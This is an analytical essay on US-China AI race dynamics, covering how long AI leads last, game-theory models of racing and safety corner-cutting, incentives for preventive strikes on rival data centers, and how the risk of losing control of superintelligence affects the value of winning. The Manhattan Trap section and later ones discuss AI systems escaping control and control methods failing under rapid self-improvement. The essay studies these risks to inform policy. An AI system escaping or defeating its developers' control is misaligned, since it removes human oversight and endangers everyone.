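The fact that private companies build most American AI does little to reassure rivals. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program mastered the game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. How long a rival expects the lead to last may matter more. A rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does, which is much easier to provide than a promise that must hold forever.

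### How long leads have lasted

So far, leads in AI have lasted months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that every frontier model from 2023 to about the start of 2026 was American. Other measurements compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) takes an open-weight model's score and counts back to the day a closed model first matched it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks models can handle, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cyber skills.

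| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to about the start of 2026 | Chinese models behind the American frontier | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Open-weight models behind closed ones, general ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models behind closed ones, length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Best open-weight model behind closed ones, cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
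| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model and the best open-weight one, behind closed ones | 93 days |

These numbers depend a lot on the day they were measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on November 4, and the other 29 days passed before Raschka checked again. He also warns that American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so their true lead could be longer. Mozilla found that the length of tasks that open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but the gap has tended to widen again whenever a company releases a new closed model.

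Reports conflict on whether the gap between American and Chinese AI is narrowing or widening. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the difference in performance between the two countries' best models at about 3 percent in October, the smallest on record. A month later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

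A lead of a few months could be small or large, depending on how much AI speeds up research. The table converts calendar leads into years of progress at the pace before that speedup.

| Speed of progress | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the old pace | 2.5 years | 6 years |
| 30 times | 7.5 years | 17.5 years |
| 100 times | 25 years | 58 years |

Aschenbrenner treats a lead of 20 to 30 years as decisive. Today's gap of about three months would amount to that only if progress sped up about 100-fold. Rendall and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers that asked about a tenfold speedup, which would make a three-month lead worth two and a half years. Even a 25-year lead in technology would not make the leader's military stronger until it had built the weapons.

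### What would make a lead last

The present gap is short partly because followers can learn from the leader. According to a joint report on Chinese AI models by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee's members want tougher policy toward China, so this finding serves their interests. If it is right, rivals can contest the lead only while American companies sell access to their best models. A company that used its best system solely for its own research would give rivals no outputs to train on, and they might not learn how far behind they were.

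Chips could also matter more than they have so far. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the American share of the world's AI computing clusters at about 75 percent in May 2025 and China's at 15 percent. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Chinese models have stayed within months of the frontier despite this gap. But if AI does the research, a country with five times the chips could run five times as many AI researchers, an advantage that would be hard to steal.

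A lead would be easier to contest if its military value depended on things that are slow to build and easy to see, such as drone fleets, ocean sensors and missile shields, because the laggard would have warning and could copy them or protect its arsenal. A lead would be harder to contest if its value came from hacking or intelligence analysis, where a new model might be useful the day it was finished.

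Better security for model weights has opposite effects on the two kinds of stability. It would stop a rival from catching up by theft, so the leader could slow down and test its systems. But a rival that lost one of its cheapest ways to stay in the race would have more reason to sabotage the model. The rival can reduce its own fear without matching the leader's AI, by making its nuclear forces harder to find. That takes time, so it would have to start before the leader's progress became so fast that decoys and new submarines would come too late.

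## Are close races or lopsided races more dangerous?

The best American and Chinese AI models are only a few months apart. In some formal models of an AI race, this closeness tempts rivals to cut safety, so a clear leader would make the race safer. In others, the danger comes from a laggard that still has some chance of winning. Nearly all of this work is about racing. The temptation to strike a rival differs because it depends on whether the gap is growing or shrinking, as well as on its size.

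### Why a narrow lead leaves little room for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues later built on this model and kept its trade-off between safety and speed, but in the original the team with the highest score (capability minus safety level) always wins. In both models, winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster 0. A team whose rival wins safely gets 1 − e, where e is enmity (η in the later model).

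Suppose all capabilities are public, team A is ahead of team B by 0.4, and the enmity between them, e, is 0.8. If A chooses a safety level of 0.5, B can pass it only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.1, for a payoff of about 0.1. B also gets 0.1 by letting A win, (1 − 0.8) × 0.5, so it has no reason to try. If A were any safer, B would gain by passing it, so the highest safety level that keeps A ahead is its lead divided by the enmity, or 0.4 / 0.8. That level falls to 0.25 if A's lead shrinks to 0.2. If the lead is 0.8 or more, A can be completely safe.

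More competitors also make the race riskier, because the top two teams are then likely to be closer together. With enmity at 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the chance of disaster is 42 percent with two teams and 67 percent with five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more competitors mean more danger, among firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a certain number of firms, they all race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The model varies the number of firms and the resources each one has, but not one firm's lead over another, so it cannot settle whether a lopsided race is safer.

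Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. In the two-team case above, the risk is zero if neither team knows its own or the other's capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both. But public information can also be safer than private information. If enmity and maximum capability are both 0.5, the risk is 78 percent when capabilities are private and 67 percent when they are public. Emery-Xu and colleagues later found that the ranking of these information conditions by risk also depends on decisiveness.

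This apparent argument for secrecy holds only because each team chooses its safety level once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. If either firm gets ahead of the safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the danger is serious enough, the firms can hold each other to a safe pace, because each knows that speeding up would make the other race. This works only if each firm quickly notices when the other speeds up. A firm that can hide a new model for a long time can build a large lead before its rival reacts, which makes cooperation collapse over a middle range of danger.

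A state that knows more about its rival is more tempted to cut corners, but is also better able to catch a rival that does. Fudenberg and Koh's setting is closer to real AI programs, which run for years and whose owners can adjust. The players in it are companies that care only about profit, although Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

### How large a lead is large enough?

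*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* focuses on the size of the lead in a race for superintelligence between two states. Each state either races, accepting a 15 percent chance of disaster if it wins, or pauses, which removes the risk but slows that state down. The paper bases the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers. The states' choices depend on four numbers.

- **Capability gap (Δ):** how far the leader is ahead, starting from 0 for equal states.
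- **Winner's advantage (W):** the prize, from 0 to 1.
- **Cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C):** how bad a disaster would be, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. It can be far larger than 1.
- **Uncertainty (σ):** how much luck affects the outcome. It is the inverse of decisiveness, so σ = 0.1 matches k = 10 in the difference form of Hirshleifer's contest function.

The paper calls the possible outcomes four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Trust, both would rather pause together than race together, but each will race if it expects the other to. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. In Preemption, both race. "Preemption" refers only to racing, since the model includes no attacks.

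Two equal states with W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 5 are in the Trust world. If both pause, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races while its rival pauses expects only 0.08, because it will probably win but risks a very costly disaster. If both race, each expects −0.33. A state that pauses while its rival races expects −0.43, because it will probably lose and would still suffer any disaster its rival caused. Each state therefore does best to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races.

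The table shows the values of C that lead to each result, worked out from the paper's formulas.

| Case | Both race | Either both race or both pause | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| Lead of 0.1, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| Lead of 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |
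| Equal states, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Never | Above 5.9 |
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Never | Above 2.2 |

A smaller prize or a less decisive race makes a pause easier, but a lead can make disaster more or less likely. Suppose C is 2, so a disaster would be twice as bad as winning is good. Two equal states might both race, with a 15 percent chance of disaster, or both pause, with none. If one of them has a lead of 0.1, a joint pause is no longer possible, and both race. If the lead is 0.2, only the laggard races, and the chance of disaster falls to about 6 percent because the laggard will probably lose. If the lead is 0.4, the laggard still races, but the chance falls to about 1 percent.

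Here racing gives a state 0.15 extra units of capability. A laggard that is 0.1 behind can therefore overtake a cautious leader, which makes the laggard eager to race and forces the leader to race too. A laggard that is 0.2 behind is still tempted, since racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. But the leader would rather pause, because it keeps a 62 percent chance of winning without causing a disaster itself. A lead therefore helps once it is bigger than what the laggard could gain by cutting corners, and a smaller lead can be worse than none.

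The paper describes pausing as a temporary halt, but in its model one of the states still wins even when both pause, so pausing is closer to carrying on with every precaution. Each state also chooses only once. A real leader could pause, watch what the laggard did, and start again, which might make pausing less risky for the leader than it is in the model.

### When the laggard is the reckless one

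A laggard may have more reason to gamble than either side in an even race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) compares runners near the end of a race. Those who are neck and neck won't cheat if they might be caught, and those far behind give up. The runners most likely to cheat are those somewhat behind who can win only by cheating.

In this model, each state's knowledge grows randomly over time, and in every period the state can deploy the most powerful technology it has, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins and −e if it loses, and both sides get −1 if there is a disaster. In one example, a laggard that deploys its best technology runs an 11 percent risk of disaster. If it waited and caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better, with a 1 percent risk.

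The effect of closing the gap depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the laggard is. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard's technology is poor, *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that the laggard will not use a risky technology until it catches up, so the race gets more dangerous as it gets closer. If hostility is high and the laggard is quite capable, the laggard takes that risk while it is behind and becomes more careful when it draws level. The leader may also take more risk, because it wants to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

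Safer technology can bring the laggard into the race. With enmity at 0.3, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard stays out if deploying its best technology has more than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. Below that level it always deploys. Reducing that chance from 18 to 16 percent could therefore increase the overall risk.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the laggard also races whenever it is behind, but this does much less harm. If the danger is high enough, the leader pauses at the edge of what is safe until the laggard catches up, and then both advance only as fast as safety research allows. The laggard's hurry helps, because the leader would be less willing to wait for a rival that was slower to catch up. But if the leader has already gone too far past the safe level, it keeps racing, because pausing would sacrifice too much growth and leave both firms exposed to the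 danger in the meantime.

Armstrong and colleagues disagree, finding a tie most dangerous, and the difference is again one of timing. In their model, two equal teams choose their safety levels at the same time, and each knows it can win by being slightly less safe than the other. When rivals can keep responding to each other, cheating now can leave them worse off later.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some support to the idea that desperate laggards take more risks, though less than its title suggests. In the experiment, 338 participants played a game in pairs for at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate payoff, but raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance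 was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Both preregistered hypotheses failed. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In exploratory analysis, an unsafe choice by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafely in the next round. Being a step ahead reduced those odds by about a quarter when both players had just played safe, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. There is thus stronger evidence that people copy a reckless opponent than that they panic about being behind. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, unlike an AI disaster, which would hit both sides.

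Racing is most dangerous when the laggard could just overcome the lead by dropping its precautions. Armstrong and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and Stafford and colleagues all find less danger once the laggard is too far behind to win this way. The danger of today's gap of a few months therefore depends on how much time a laboratory could save by skipping tests. If that is also a few months, the present race is near the most dangerous point. Nobody has good figures for the time saved, and it might change quickly if AI did more of the testing.

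### A clear leader and the motive to strike

A common argument holds that a large lead prevents war. The political scientist A.F.K. Organski reasoned that the stronger side can get what it wants without fighting, and the weaker side would be foolish to attack. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticizes the case for racing ahead without safety rules and traces part of it to Organski. Rendall and colleagues point to an older tradition, going back to Thucydides, that blames wars on uneven growth and the shifts in power it causes.

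These views can be reconciled because Organski's argument applies to a lead that already exists, while the fear of uneven growth applies to the period when one side is pulling away. Both fit the earlier two-period case, where the condition for a preventive attack depends on how far a state expects its chance of winning to fall. The risk of a strike may therefore be highest when one side in a close race is about to pull ahead.

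The size of the lead still matters if the race will soon end with a single winner, because the laggard's chance of winning will then fall to zero unless it acts. To show how much, the table extends the earlier sabotage example and gives the lowest chance of success at which each side would attack. The prize is 10, decisiveness (m) is 3, and retaliation lowers the attacker's payoff by 1. This time, a successful attack ends the rival's program completely.

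| Division of research effort | Laggard attacks if its chance of success is above | Leader attacks if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 20% | 20% |
| 60 to 40 | 13% | 44% |
| 70 to 30 | 11% | Never worth it |
| 90 to 10 | 10% | Never worth it |

In an even race, both sides have some reason to attack and therefore reason to fear each other, so either might strike preemptively as well as preventively. In a lopsided race, only the laggard has much to gain from attacking, so the danger is that it will strike preventively. As the laggard falls further behind, its temptation to attack grows quickly at first and then hardly at all, because a state with a 7 percent chance of winning has almost as little to lose as one with no chance.

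The table assumes that the two sides are equally good at attacking, which becomes less likely as the gap grows. A state that is far behind in AI may also be behind in hacking, and the leader's systems may be better at finding intruders. A distant laggard would then be more willing to attack but less able to succeed, at least by hacking. The greater worry is a laggard that expects to lose but can still do serious damage. The racing model of Stafford and colleagues has a similar laggard, frustrated but capable, and they note that its incentives resemble those behind preventive attacks.

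A leader with a comfortable lead has little to gain from attacking unless it expects to lose that lead. Stafford and colleagues suggest that if spies can steal almost any secret, a state with a temporary advantage will take more short-term risk to exploit it. They are referring to hasty deployment, but fear of losing the lead could also drive a state to attack its rival's data centers before the rival catches up. The United States might be tempted to do this if export controls stopped working and Chinese laboratories were about to draw level.

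Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is one of the few modelers to include hostile action. In Root's basic game, the United States and China would grow most if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other no matter what the other does, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" produced by AGI, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and each makes the contest less stable. None of these additions varies the size of the lead. The model therefore supports the view that AGI could lead rivals to sabotage each other, but not any view about whether sabotage is more likely in close or lopsided races.

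*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin, et al., 2024) draws on 43 sessions, held between 2020 and 2024, of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. The facilitators recalled that races often split the players into national blocs, and that the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most powerful AI. This fits the idea that a losing side attacks while it still can, since the deployment would have settled the race. The facilitators also recalled that several teams often reached such AI at the same time, so lopsided endings were not the rule.

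These are only recollections, and players who start a war in a game do not have to live with the result. The game also assumes that radically transformative AI is possible, which real governments may doubt until late in the race. Still, the facilitators said that running it made them much more concerned about a direct military conflict over AI.

A state that is falling behind can make a crisis more dangerous without attacking. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated nuclear launch systems, such as the "dead hand", might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. A steadily widening lead could therefore reduce corner-cutting in AI labs while making accidental nuclear war more likely.

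Sharing some technology might calm some close and lopsided rivalries. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. They compare it to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered states help with civilian nuclear power if they gave up nuclear weapons. When the rewards of coming first are high, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. If the laggard falls too far behind, it can no longer threaten to start racing again, so the leader no longer needs to keep its side of the deal.

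Sharing knowledge with the laggard works better than paying it to stay out of the race. The leader would stop paying once it was far enough ahead, and the laggard would foresee this. Shared knowledge cannot be taken back, and it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to honor the bargain. Sharing also limits how far the laggard's prospects can fall, which weakens its motive for a preventive attack.

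The risk of a strike is therefore lowest when both sides expect the gap between them to stay about the same, whether it is wide or narrow. A sudden widening is the most dangerous change, particularly while the laggard can still do damage. A government that tried to make the race safer by pulling far ahead would first have to pass through this dangerous period.

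## Does the risk of losing control make the prize worth less?

If the winner of an AI race lost control of its system, it would suffer along with everyone else. This risk ought to make the prize less attractive and weaken the temptation to race or strike for it.

Suppose a government values winning the race at 100 and losing it at 0, and sees a 10 percent chance that the winner will lose control. If it thinks losing control would be as bad as losing the race, the prize is still worth 90, and its plans will hardly change. If it values losing control at −1,000, the prize is worth −10. So how much the risk lowers the prize's value depends as much on how much worse the government thinks losing control would be than losing the race as on how likely it thinks losing control is.

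A government also has to consider what its rival will do if it holds back, and formal models differ on whether the risk of losing control still restrains either side once that is taken into account. These models cover only racing. The motive to strike is different, because a state can also fear that its rival will lose control.

### The Manhattan Trap

People who want the United States to race for superintelligence usually assume that it would bring a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument and infer that losing control would be worse and more likely as a result. It would be worse because a system able to defeat the world's strongest armed forces could also defeat the state that built it. It would be more likely because a system could outmatch every rival, including the rivals' own AI, only by improving extremely fast. Control methods that worked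 on weaker systems might fail, with almost no time to find new ones, and a race would leave even less time. On this argument, the larger the advantage a government expects, the more it should subtract from its value for the danger of losing control.

The link is weaker if a leader gains its advantage slowly, for example by earning more and buying more chips. Katzke and Futerman think this is less likely, because rivals would have time to interfere or keep up. They also argue that even a perfectly controlled superintelligence could make winning worth less to a democracy, since the few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. This might worry voters more than it would worry the people in charge.

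They give an example of a state that would race anyway. In it, the United States is close to building a superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it regards Chinese dominance and a Chinese loss of control as equally disastrous. A state that cares only about survival will take the 10 percent risk. But if inspections could bring the chance that China builds one below 10 percent, it would hold back.

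Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, meaning that each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too, so inspections could be far from perfect and still be enough. The threshold is this low because racing alone is worth only 2. If it were worth 9, a state should hold back only if it thought its rival would probably do the same.

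### When restraint can hold

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives a condition for restraint in a model where two countries each choose a cautious or an accelerated program and exactly one of them reaches AGI. The country that reaches AGI gets A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of reaching it, but a cautious country facing an accelerated one has a lower chance, x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers the harm from loss of control, misuse and war.

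Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3. The table gives one country's expected payoff.

| Choices | Payoff if c is 1 | Payoff if c is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates and its rival is cautious | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| It is cautious and its rival accelerates | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

When c is 1, each country does better to accelerate whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 5, although both would get 6 if they were cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 3, a country with a cautious rival does better to be cautious too, so restraint can hold. This is possible whenever c exceeds (0.5 − x) × (A − B), which is 1.6 here. That threshold is the part of the first-mover advantage of 8 that a country could expect to gain by accelerating, so the danger need not exceed the whole advantage.

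In the last two rows, by contrast, the rival accelerates, and accelerating beats caution by 1.6 in both columns because the rival has already exposed both countries to the danger. A race between two countries that expect each other to race is therefore stable however high c is.

In a second version, the countries choose again each round and earn something from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. If c is 1 and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, joint caution holds as long as it earns a country at least 0.07 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 percent, caution has to earn at least 0.6 more, so restraint gets harder as AGI gets closer. It is unclear why caution would earn more in the meantime, since faster developers usually have better products to sell. Restraint is easier if countries can detect a breach and punish it by racing from then on.

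Detection is central to Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They propose adding a processor to AI chips that could prove to other countries what the chips had done, or enforce agreed rules on them. They value an agreement at 1 to each side, and both defeat and catastrophe at 0. A state has no reason to break the agreement as long as

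value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning after breaking it first < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, the agreement holds unless a state thinks it has more than a 74 percent chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie expect quick detection to keep that chance closer to 50 percent. If winning is worth 2, however, the agreement fails if a state thinks its chance is 56 percent.

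Rules enforced by the chips themselves would prevent most breaches, but a state that got around them might gain a larger lead because its rivals would still be obeying them. Aarne and Petrie also concede that a state would probably rather be conquered than see humanity destroyed. If so, defeat is less bad than they assume, and breaking the agreement may be more tempting.

### When the danger cancels out

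*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance scholar David Tan, reaches the opposite result. In its model, two states are close to AGI, and each can deploy it at any moment. The first to deploy invests 1. Its AGI has a 50 percent chance of being safe, in which case that state gets the whole prize, V. Otherwise, a catastrophe occurs and each state loses 10.

1. Deploying first is worth 0.5 × V − 0.5 × 10 − 1, or 0.5V − 6.
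2. Letting the rival deploy first is worth −0.5 × 10, or −5, because the catastrophe hits the follower as well.
3. Deploying first is therefore the better of the two once V is above 2.
4. Deploying first is worth more than nothing only once V is above 12.

If V is 5, a state expects to lose 3.5 by deploying and 5 by letting its rival go first, so it deploys. Tan calls the range between 2 and 12 the "suicide region". In the third step, the expected loss of 5 from catastrophe is on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out. If the loss from a catastrophe is 100 instead of 10, the figure in the fourth step rises to 102, but the figure in the third stays at 2. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range in which states deploy at a loss, but doesn't deter them from deploying.

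Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a nuclear first strike can expect to survive, so the risk of catastrophe weighs only against attacking. The prize needed to justify a strike therefore rises with the severity of the catastrophe, from 12 to 102 with the same numbers.

Tan therefore expects that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would barely slow the race if it only persuaded states that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought. It might also persuade them that AGI is less likely to be safe. If the chance of safety fell from 50 to 25 percent, states would deploy at 4 instead of 2, but deployment would not be worthwhile until 34.

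One remedy is to share the prize. If the follower gets a share S, the leader gains only 1 − 2S of the prize by going first. A share of 5/11, or about 45 percent, closes the gap because states then wait until V reaches 22, when deployment starts to benefit the two of them together. If the loss from a catastrophe is 100, the share has to be about 49.5 percent. The winner would have to hand over almost half its gains after becoming strong enough to refuse, so the plan faces the commitment problem.

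The other remedy is a deposit that a state forfeits if it deploys AGI without an independent safety certificate. To close the gap completely, the deposit would have to be twice each state's loss from a global catastrophe. Tan accepts that nobody could post that much, but argues that a smaller deposit would still delay deployment.

### Why the models disagree

Tan's explanation is that Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race begins, whereas a state already racing must take its rival's speed as given. This is partly right, but timing matters only because it affects whether waiting can stop anyone from deploying. In the second step, Tan assumes that if one state waits, the other will certainly deploy.

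Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability r and that both states get 0 if neither deploys. Waiting then has an expected payoff of −5r, and the table shows how large the prize must be for a state to deploy.

| Chance that the rival deploys if a state waits | Catastrophe costs 10 | Catastrophe costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 3 | 12 |
| 50% | 7 | 52 |
| 0% | 12 | 102 |

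The danger cancels out only in the top row. If a state thinks there is even a one in ten chance that its rival will hold back, the worse catastrophe raises the threshold from 3 to 12. Abraham and colleagues get both results because their model includes both rivals that accelerate (top row) and rivals that are cautious (bottom row).

Waiting can also help if the rival deploys later with a better-tested system. Suppose the rival's AGI would then have an 80 percent chance of being safe. Waiting would be worth −2 instead of −5, and a state would not deploy first until V reached 8. Safety also improves with time in Tan's model, but the model compares leading and following at the same level of safety.

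In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, their September 2026 model of two firms, Fudenberg and Koh let one side reduce the danger by itself, because a leader that slows down gives safety research time to catch up. Suppose safety research can keep up with development at half of full speed. A firm at full speed raises its own profits at a rate of 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's at 10 percent. There are then three possibilities, depending on the yearly risk of disaster when a firm runs ahead of safety research:

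- **Below 5 percent:** the firms race, because neither has enough to gain from keeping to the safe pace.
- **Between 5 and 10 percent:** they may race or keep to the safe pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.
- **Above 10 percent:** an all-out race cannot last, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

Faster safety research lowers both limits. If it could keep up with 90 percent of full speed, the limits would fall to 1 and 2 percent. In this model, enough danger restrains a race, the reverse of Tan's result.

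In the middle range, the outcome depends on how much the rivals trust each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models firms that cannot restart once they stop, and that suspect their rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is moderate, the firms may stop at once or race until disaster strikes. If it is high, an endless race between two rational firms is very unlikely. When trust is moderate, detecting sooner that a rival has stopped can make things worse, because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

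In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would favor a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. If both meant it, their companies are in a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

### How large is the risk?

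Nobody can measure the chance of losing control of a system that does not yet exist, so the available figures are judgments. Aarne and Petrie cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They use 10 percent for an uncontrolled race because they think the respondents were allowing for some cooperation between countries and may have left out lesser disasters, such as a war over AI.

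The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives much higher figures in a worked example where three companies develop AI at full speed for 18 months. It puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent, or about 40 percent if a government caps the risk each company may take. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses 75 percent as the upper end of a range and also tries 25 percent.

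The public is worried too. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, cites polls that an AI agent looked up. In February 2026, 63 percent of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2 percent said too slowly. In an October 2025 Yahoo News/YouGov poll, 53 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday destroy humanity. These polls measure how people feel about AI more than how likely a disaster is. According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 people closer to the technology signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. Critics reply that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

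Under Aarne and Petrie's condition, a state would break an agreement if its chance of winning were above a certain threshold. The table shows how much that threshold depends on these estimates.

| Chance of catastrophe in a race | Winning is worth 1.5 times the agreement | Winning is worth 2 times | Winning is worth 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 53% | 11% |
| 25% | 89% | 67% | 13% |
| 40% | Never breaks it | 83% | 17% |
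| 75% | Never breaks it | Never breaks it | 40% |

If winning is worth only a little more than the agreement, a 40 percent risk of catastrophe is enough to prevent a race. If it is worth ten times as much, a state with an even chance of winning would race even at a 75 percent risk. Aarne and Petrie think winning would be worth 2 to 10 times as much as the agreement to states that wanted unlimited territory and resources, but they consider a figure of 1.5 more reasonable. This assumes that catastrophe is no worse than defeat. If a state valued the agreement at 1, winning at 10 and catastrophe at −10 instead of 0, it would need an 83 percent chance of winning to race at a 40 percent risk, not 17 percent.

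Gan estimates how much of the racing comes from the prize and how much from each company's bearing only part of the danger it creates. In Gan's example, three racing companies finish the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they all followed a common rule, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to about 4 percent. The prize accounts for about 65 percent of the difference in risk, or 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent. These shares are uncertain because Gan chooses the strength of the prize's pull so that companies devote half their computing power to research, which means that anything else that makes them hurry, such as pressure from investors, counts as part of the prize.

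Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. In the model, it may lower the risk by increasing safety effort, but it does not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by speeding up.

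### Does a rival's unsafe AI give a state another reason to strike?

The risk of losing control lowers the value of winning but does little to reduce the fear of losing. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation*, another forum post, argues that the first state with an AGI able to dominate others would threaten them, either by coercing them or by accidentally losing control of the AGI. A state that is falling behind therefore has both dangers to fear. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States fears a Chinese project equally whether or not China would control the result.

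In the two-period case of preventive attack, A would attack over a contestable lead only if a war cost it less than 0.5 in total. Suppose B's AI has a 10 percent chance of escaping control, which would cost A 20. The risk cuts the later prize from 10 to 9, which by itself would lower the limit to 0.4. But an attack also has an even chance of ending B's program, which would spare A an expected loss of 1. The limit therefore rises to 1.4, so the danger makes war more likely overall. This assumes that A would not go on to build an equally dangerous system.

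A state could have this motive even if B were not winning. It might fear a reckless project in a country that could never dominate it. MAIM is a plan to deter bids for sole dominance, but a state could make the same threat of sabotage against a project it merely thought careless.

A temporary setback to B's program is also worth more to A if A fears an accident rather than subordination. A year's delay may only postpone subordination, but it may give safety research enough time to find a way to keep B from losing control. In Gan's example, each extra month that companies developing at full speed gain by slowing down lowers the cumulative risk of catastrophe, measured as a sum of monthly risks, by about 8 percentage points. Sabotage would bring this benefit only if B did not cut its safety tests to make up the lost time, and a government under attack might well cut them.

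There is more room for a peaceful bargain over accidents than over dominance. B gains what A loses if B comes to dominate, but both lose if B's AI escapes control. B therefore has its own reason to be careful, and could let A check its safety tests without giving up its lead. B would still have to protect its technical secrets, and A would have to trust the results.

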